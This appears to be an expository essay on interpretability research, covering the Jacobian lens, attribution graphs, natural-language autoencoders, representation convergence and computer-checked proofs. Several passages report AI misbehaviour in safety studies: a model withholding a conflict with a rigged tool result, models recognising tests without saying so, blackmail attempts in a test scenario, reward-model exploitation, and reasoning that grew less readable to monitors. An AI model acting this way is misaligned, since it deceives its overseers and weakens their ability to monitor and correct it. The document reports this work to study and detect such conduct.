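Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied this test to a step that a model never writes down. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and a pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the activations along a direction for "spider" and a direction for "ant" and swapped the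 two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's top answer changed to 6.

They repeated this on 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. This makes it less likely that the exchange altered the answer directly because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8".

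Failures are harder to interpret because they occurred mainly where the original concept was weakly present along its supposed direction, so the researchers may have been changing the wrong pattern. Even a success shows only that the pattern affects the answer, and other parts of the network may also contribute.

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph maps many of these effects for a single answer. Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025, using an 18-layer language model:

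1. Researchers train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what part of the network computes.
2. They substitute it for that part, which gives a "replacement model" made of features that people can try to label.
3. They run the replacement model on one prompt and hold fixed its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then its strength multiplied by a connection weight, and these effects add up.
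4. They work backwards from the answer and keep the features that contributed most.

Suppose one feature has strength 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to the answer "yes", while another has strength 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the answer "no". The first adds 2 to "yes" and the second adds 1.2 to "no", so "yes" is ahead before counting any other features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was processing the question. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result but had less influence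 on the reply. This explains where the model's answer came from, but a graph of arithmetic features cannot show whether the model was concealing the conflict.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the original method was far from a general explanation of a model. They chose their published examples from these successes. The method held attention patterns fixed, so it could not show why the model attended to one word and ignored another, which on many prompts was the main thing to explain. The researchers later extended the graphs to cover attention.

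### Turning activations into sentences

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in prose instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close.

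This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which another model had guessed which features of a passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. After this first stage, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

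The descriptions also have some causal connection to behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

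Descriptions often contain false details, however. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and so were claims that recurred over several neighbouring words. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was given, because nobody has a list of the model's internal states against which to check the rest.

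### The part a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which internal patterns a model is in a position to express. They began with the activations h at some layer and the activations h<sub>final</sub> at the last layer, from which the model's next word follows directly. A small change in h shifts h<sub>final</sub>, both at the same word and at later ones. The researchers measured these shifts on a thousand prompts and averaged them:

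J = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the table that the model uses to choose words, gives a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one sentence. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of shifts like J. J-space is their name for the activations that can be made by combining a small number of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25.

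The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers split the model's representation of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another by swapping one part at a time. Swapping the inside part, which held only 6–7% of a concept's variance, put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which held about 93%, did so in 5%. Real activations can therefore be nearly as lopsided as the invented example with sport and cooking.

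The division was less sharp for unspoken reasoning steps. The part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the part outside it did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in every case, so its presence alone did not show whether the model was using it.

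In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties made it answer 65 but did not change where it broke its lines.

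According to Anthropic's summary of this work, blocking the J-space left the model able to speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar, but it did much worse at tasks that required several silent steps. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders found outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping, which people can describe even if the model cannot report them.

The 10% figure for the Jacobian lens is compatible with the 60–80% of the variance that natural-language autoencoders recover from text, because the autoencoders' reconstructor is itself a whole language model. Given a description of a formal history that breaks off in the middle of a name, the reconstructor can fill in much of the grammatical detail that usually goes with such a passage. The Jacobian lens has no language model to fill in detail, and it is limited to single words and word pieces. Neither figure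 measures the share of a model's activity that people understand.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the lens works outside Anthropic too. The larger experiments all come from Anthropic, which made the models they study.

### When AI explains AI

A person cannot label millions of features by hand. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a much older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

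Models now also judge the explanations that other models write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 represents a safety test as a test without writing that it does. They produced descriptions at 50 points in each transcript, and an AI grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 mentioned a test. The grader flagged more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 had never mentioned a test in writing.

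Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. But a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts, since each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged, and a sample of 186 is too small to rule out that error rate with much confidence. Better evidence comes from ordinary coding conversations, where the grader flagged 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote eleven tests to make them more realistic, the rate of flags fell or stayed the same on all of them.

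In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Agents with natural-language autoencoders could discover this without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Another model graded the agents' reports. Two authors had adjusted its instructions until its grades matched their own on 22 reports, so that agreement is not an independent test of the grader. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had trained the flaw in deliberately, whereas nobody would know it in a real investigation.

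Even when people cannot check every explanation, they can still check what an explanation implies. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the question translated into English but the answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. Anyone could read the examples and see the mismatch without trusting the model that wrote the descriptions.

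Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-written safety documents may look coherent without giving the people in charge any real understanding. The same can happen in interpretability research if one model writes the explanations, another grades them, and a person reads only the final score. That person needs evidence from outside this process, such as a prediction that could have failed or a flaw someone planted without telling the investigators.

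### Training models to be followable

The other way to scale is to train a model to produce work that is easier to follow. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with "prover-verifier games" on school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right ones from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for incorrect solutions that did. This gave the verifier practice at spotting errors, and in the rounds that rewarded correct solutions, the prover had to write ones that a weaker reader could check.

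People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When OpenAI trained a model only to reach correct answers, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its work. But training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it. People could also solve these problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on problems they couldn't solve.

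A model can do in writing some of the reasoning it would otherwise do internally. When Gurnee and colleagues blocked the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its accuracy on school mathematics if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. People can read these steps to follow the model's reasoning, as long as the steps remain informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less informative to monitors.

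Gurnee and colleagues also tried to influence the silent part. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the lens. Removing the patterns for such words raised the score to 0.22, which suggests that patterns people could read accounted for most of the improvement in this test.

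### The dispute over aims

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that interpretability was urgent because AI systems were becoming powerful faster than people were learning to understand them. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his remark that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The results from 2026 show that it can detect some problems, but not how many it misses.

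Google DeepMind had become more sceptical of sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that they were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and later that year it argued that researchers should judge interpretability by its usefulness on practical tasks. The result is a good reason to use probes for problems that researchers have already identified, but sparse autoencoders were supposed to discover problems that nobody had thought of, and a probe can't help with that.

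Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in May 2025 and called the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. They doubted that anyone could compress the workings of an enormous network into an account a person could grasp, and recommended studying its high-level patterns, as scientists do with other complex systems. The Jacobian lens is a partial step in that direction, because researchers can use it to read such patterns without tracing the weights that produce them. But researchers who ignore the details may not notice when a high-level pattern stops being a good guide to the network's behavior.

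Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that the hope of complete transparency is "in vain" and that people will have to rely on partial interpretations. He borrows an example from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The linguist cannot tell whether the word refers to the animal, its ears or its posture. Similarly, an image classifier whose training images show wolves only in snow may apply the label "wolf" to snow.

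The example shows why a label for a feature is always open to doubt, but interpretability researchers can test a label by experiment. They can show the classifier a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield, or change the suspected feature and see whether the classifier's output changes. Each test rules out some interpretations, and people can discover that a wolf detector is responding to snow without having a complete account of how it works.

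Some ambiguity may survive such tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that even very small networks can have several explanations that all meet the usual standards. A simple case is the rule "A or B, but not both", which can be computed as "at least one of them, and not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The intermediate steps differ, but the output is always the same. If a network contains signals that fit both methods, researchers may have no basis for choosing one as the real mechanism. The choice matters mainly if the two explanations predict different behaviour in a situation nobody has tested.

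Finding an explanation can also be too much work for a computer. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, are computationally intractable in the worst case. Even a network with 100 components has far too many subsets to try one by one. The proofs apply to methods guaranteed to work on every network. They also identified less demanding versions of the problem that computers can solve quickly. In practice, researchers use shortcuts that often find a good circuit, but not necessarily the smallest one.

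### Which kinds of opacity the tools reduce

Opacity of access has clearly decreased. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. Neither the original answers alone nor a printout of unlabelled activations would have revealed this tendency.

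The tools only partly reduce opacity of length, because they can replace one long record with another. A natural-language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the descriptions of a single layer would total about five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical even to produce descriptions for every token of much longer transcripts, so they study selected sections. Attribution graphs are shorter, but each explains only one answer. When many answers depend on the same few features, however, explaining those features saves people from examining each answer separately.

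Opacity of concept decreases only if there is a description that people can understand. The Jacobian lens can show a new combination of familiar words, such as "prompt" and "injection" for an attempt to slip instructions into a model's input, but it has no word for a pattern that nobody has named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some of the information in activations may be "unverbalizable", in which case their method might miss it too. Researchers may still be able to locate such a pattern, change it and measure the effects, but Pierucci and colleagues stress that this is different from being able to say what it means.

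Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens sometimes gives lists of words they cannot make sense of. These lists may be noise from the averaging, familiar concepts that take more than one word to name, or real content that the researchers do not recognise.

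## Whether AI models use concepts that people lack, 2019–2026

Some researchers expect that as AI models improve, they will use more concepts that people lack, while others expect capable models to end up with the same concepts as people.

### A curve that rises and then falls

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warns that the post gives his own interpretation of what Olah believes. The conjecture is about how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable:

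1. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each input has a single coefficient.
2. Larger models are harder. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes.
3. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper. Olah had found the vision network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, which is older and weaker.
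4. Around human-level performance the trend stops, and models move towards "still crisp but now quite alien concepts".

Hubinger suspects that interpretability falls at the end of the curve only because the curve is for an unaided human overseer. With AI help, he thinks, interpretability might keep rising or level off. But if the AI understands a concept and gives the person only a verdict, the person still doesn't understand the concept.

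Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested the rising part of the curve in 2023. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit in a vision network and pictures that did not, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the latest ones seemed harder. This is evidence against a steady rise, but it does not show that the newer models use alien concepts, because a unit that responds to several familiar things is also hard to predict.

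### Reasons to expect the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to doubt the last part of Olah's curve. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 as three claims. First, most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters elsewhere. The temperature and pressure of a gas are summaries of this kind. Second, many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Third, people use these summaries as their everyday concepts.

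The third claim matters most for opacity, and it could be false even if the other two are true. Entropy is a very useful summary of a gas, but people had no concept of it until the nineteenth century. An AI system might find other summaries that people have not found yet.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three causes: each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, larger models are more likely to find the best of those that remain, and training favours simple solutions.

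They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns how often two things occur together compared with chance, and represents their similarity as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If a beach appears in 1% of scenes, the sea in 1%, and both together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance (0.005 / 0.0001). A model that learns from photographs and a model that learns from captions would both learn this ratio, provided that every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption and neither loses any information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not meet this condition, since nobody can photograph a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

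To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then used a language model to make a similar list for its caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 pictures they used, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

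### The dispute over convergence

Larger models can also look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Wider layers score higher on some similarity measures even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score well by chance.

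Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and rerunning the whole comparison each time. This gave a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data rarely exceeded. If the maximum score is 1 and the raw score is s, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

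They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a global measure, which compares all the similarities in the data at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of the overlap between nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

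Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. In the larger collection, a car's neighbours might be cars in the same pose for a vision model and captions naming the same make for a language model. The overlap stayed stable for the nearest 1% of items, so the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

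Two papers from 2026 challenge the Aristotelian conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also converge on a global structure, the tree that connects all the items with the shortest total length of links. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues may have removed a real global trend by calibrating the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, this calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

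*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept. For example, two models might both group pictures of polar bears together, one because of the animal and the other because of the snow.

### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

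Even complete convergence between models would not show that they use human concepts, because two models could converge on a distinction that no person has ever drawn. Pierucci and colleagues therefore distinguish whether models share a representation from whether people can interpret it. Convergence might also result partly from developers' design choices. Huh and colleagues note that many developers aim for human-like reasoning, so the resulting models may agree even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

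Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that different neural networks can use the same patterns in images, including patterns that people do not see. They altered small photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, for example classifying a dog as a cat, and then gave each photograph the incorrect label. The photographs looked unchanged to people, so the new labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these photographs alone, and it classified about 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The slight alterations therefore contained real information about what cats, for example, look like, and both networks could use it.

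This is good evidence that models use patterns that people do not. But people miss these patterns because they cannot see them, which is different from being unable to understand them. Researchers can use software to measure and amplify a faint pattern, just as astronomers use instruments to study infrared light.

### Comparisons with human perception and brains

Huh and colleagues compared models with people directly, using colour words. They found that models trained only on text arrange colours in roughly the same way as human perception does. These models must have learned the arrangement from the way people write.

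Vision models, however, have not consistently become more like people as they have become more accurate. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which uses brain recordings and behavioural tests to measure how brain-like a network is. Networks that recognised objects better also scored higher, but this relationship weakened once accuracy on the standard ImageNet test passed 70%. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared which parts of a picture people and 84 networks rely on, and found that the more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. But they could also train networks to rely on the same parts as people while becoming more accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't require a network to depart from human strategies.

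Training may affect how closely a model's judgments match people's more than size does. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. A model's training data and training goal had a much larger effect on how well it matched people's choices than its size and design, which had almost no effect.

For language, the answer depends on what is measured. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues used models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The largest models did about 15% better than the smallest. In the same year, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. One reason is that large models have memorised so much text that they can predict names and rare phrases that surprise human readers, which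 does not require concepts that people lack.

Accurate predictions of brain scans also cannot rule out that a model uses concepts people lack. Researchers predict a scan from the model's activations by fitting a formula that gives little weight to activations that don't help. A model could therefore predict scans very well and still have thousands of features with no counterpart in the brain.

### New words for machine concepts

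Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts and propose coining new words for those concepts. People already do this among themselves. Chess players say "fork" to avoid describing a double attack every time, and English speakers coined "doomscroll" when they needed the word.

A new word can also help researchers avoid assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. In 2017 OpenAI found that one unit in a network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has examined.

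They tried the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary, changing only the list of numbers that represents each new word. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, the length of a response and the diversity of several responses, and putting these words in a prompt gave people some control over both. A third word, "good<sub>M</sub>", stood for the model's own concept of a good response, and people could study the responses it produced to learn what that concept covered.

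Hewitt and some of his colleagues tested the method further in October 2025, with concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They asked the model to describe each new word in ordinary English. Because a description can sound right and still be wrong, they then replaced the word with its description in a prompt to see whether it had the same effect. They also found what they called machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in a similar way.

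Most of these tests used concepts that people already have, so they mainly show that a model can learn a new word from people. It is harder for people to learn one from a model, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone, they say a new word is useful when its concept lies in this range. They therefore think chess champions were good candidates for learning AlphaZero's ideas.

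Hewitt and colleagues do not think larger models will close the gap between human and machine concepts by themselves, and they expect superhuman machines to widen it. That widening is plausible but not certain, because a machine can outperform people by calculating faster with familiar concepts.

### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a machine concept without a human counterpart would be. They define three sets:

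- M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to a human concept.
- X = M \ H contains the rest, which they call xeno-representations.

If a model distinguishes places from people, polite requests from rude ones, and two kinds of situation that nobody can describe, the first two distinctions belong to H and the last to X. Human concepts that the model lacks are in none of the sets. Hewitt and colleagues use the same letters differently, with H covering every human concept, whether or not a machine shares it.

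Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it reliably, tell when it is active, and change it with predictable effects. To interpret it, they must also say what it represents. Smell illustrates how they could identify a representation without being able to interpret it. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a neural network can learn to sort odours from those responses even if its categories have no names.

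A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can identify the structure repeatedly across a defined range of situations.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself remains stable.

For the second criterion, researchers should compare the change with random changes of the same size, since any large change may alter a model's output. They should also test the effect on new data, because anyone who searches thousands of patterns will find some that seem to have an effect by chance.

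The third criterion cannot distinguish a concept that people are unable to form from one they have not thought of yet. The small network that learned modular arithmetic would have met all three criteria for someone who had never heard of Fourier transforms, but that person would have understood it after a course in mathematics.

Pierucci and colleagues have so far given only hypothetical examples. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "an expectation that turns out wrong", but that phrase could be only an approximation of a narrower relation that the model uses. Training agents together might also produce concepts that people lack. Agents rewarded for cooperating have developed codes that work almost perfectly but that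 people find hard to interpret. These codes could still stand for ordinary things, so researchers would need to work out what the agents use them to distinguish.

### What a search for human concepts will find

Interpretability research has mostly found familiar concepts, such as places, refusals and grammatical number. Pierucci and colleagues compare the scarcity of unfamiliar ones to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers have mostly looked for human concepts. For example, someone who trains a detector on sentences labelled "true" and "false" can learn how a model represents truth, but won't find a distinction that the labels don't include.

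Methods such as sparse autoencoders find features without using labels, but researchers still tend to judge those features by whether a person can name them. Features that nobody can name may end up in an appendix or go unreported. A fairer survey would choose features at random, measure how much each one affects the model's behaviour, and report how many have no clear interpretation.

Such a survey would show that X is small if nearly every influential feature turned out to be familiar. If a large share of the features remained unexplained, the result would be harder to interpret, because many of them might be mixtures of familiar ones. For example, most of GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, but the low scores alone are not evidence that GPT-2 XL uses concepts that people lack.

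### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a model has more possible distinctions than people can describe. It treats a property of the model as a set of internal states, namely those in which the property holds. They rely on Georg Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. The reasoning can be spelled out as follows:

1. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions could go into one endless list: d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub>, d<sub>3</sub> and so on.
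2. Suppose that the model has infinitely many possible states, and assign a different state to each description: z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>, z<sub>3</sub> and so on.
3. Form a set S by including z<sub>n</sub> exactly when the property that d<sub>n</sub> describes does not include it.
4. S differs from the first described property over z<sub>1</sub>, from the second over z<sub>2</sub>, and so on. No description picks out S.

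The proof is valid, but its only premise about neural networks is that they have infinitely many states. A bucket of water also has infinitely many states if the positions of its molecules can vary continuously. So the bucket has indescribable properties too, as does a human brain, but nobody would infer that the water uses concepts people lack.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and argue from the length of descriptions instead of from infinity. A system with N states has 2<sup>N</sup> properties, most of which have no short description. But this is also true of ordinary objects that people understand, such as a set of ten light switches. The switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states and 2<sup>1,024</sup> properties, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. With 26 letters and a space, people can write only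 about 10<sup>286</sup> different descriptions of up to 200 characters, so fewer than one property in 10<sup>21</sup> can have a description that short.

The counting argument also does not apply to the distinctions that real networks compute. If a trained network computes a distinction, its code and weights, with a rule for reading off the result, are a finite description of that distinction. No real network therefore computes a set that has no finite description. The description may be billions of numbers long and useless to a reader. The question is then whether a shorter one exists, and counting cannot settle that for a particular network.

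Pierucci and colleagues say that most mathematically possible properties are arbitrary divisions that a model never uses, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model has representations outside H.

### Beyond reach or not yet learned

Such experiments would have to establish whether people can learn the patterns a model uses. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. Given photographs from one man and one woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. It was using some pattern that no doctor had a name for, but its accuracy alone did not show whether doctors could learn that pattern.

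People can understand a pattern if, after studying labelled photographs, they can classify new ones, explain what they look for and say when it misleads them. Failure is much weaker evidence that they can't, because they might succeed with a better teacher or diagram. To make failure informative, researchers would have to vary the lessons, give people months instead of an hour, and include easier patterns that the same people do learn. If scores on the hard pattern still stayed at chance, it would be reasonable to suspect a limit on human understanding.

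Researchers could then investigate the cause, for example by giving the same lessons to artificial students that differ only in how many items they can hold in memory at once. If students with small memories always failed and those with large memories succeeded, the obstacle would probably be capacity, which people might get around with pencil and paper. The obstacle would be cognitive closure only if no aid could overcome it.

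A list of unrelated facts may be too long for anyone to memorise, but nothing in it is hard to understand, and it doesn't help predict cases outside it. Developers train models to handle new cases, which favours patterns with some regularity, and people can often learn these once someone points them out. A concept that no person could understand would have to be regular enough for a model to learn from examples, yet impossible to break into parts that a person could understand. Neither the experiments with new words nor the work on xeno-representations has identified such a concept in a trained model.

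## Proofs checked by computer before people understood them, 1976–2026

In mathematics, a computer can verify an AI's result before anyone understands it. People then know from the start that there is something to understand, and experts can report from month to month how much of it they follow. Several AI-written proofs from the autumn of 2026 therefore offer a way to measure how quickly people catch up.

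### Proofs that nobody could survey

Mathematicians faced this situation long before language models existed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
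2. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them.
3. For each arrangement, the computer showed that four colours are enough for a map containing it if they are enough for every smaller map.
4. By step 1, four colours are enough for every smaller map. They are therefore enough for this one too, which is a contradiction.

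The third step took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians should be able to survey a proof, which means reading and understanding it from beginning to end. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon who proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read. If the other Martians accept these because "Simon says", they are relying on his record rather than on an argument. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was similar.

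Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way of checking it. On his view, a proof that no one can survey is still a proof, but people need some other way to find out whether it is correct. Proof assistants, which are computer programs that check every logical step, later provided one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant to verify the whole of the four-colour theorem.

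Even so, a check could not give mathematicians the understanding they also wanted. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and reflected a "continuing desire for human understanding".

Tom Hales had the opposite problem with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. He understood his strategy well, but other people could not confirm the details, so he turned to a proof assistant. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations, and that after years of work the journal's referees could not certify all of it.

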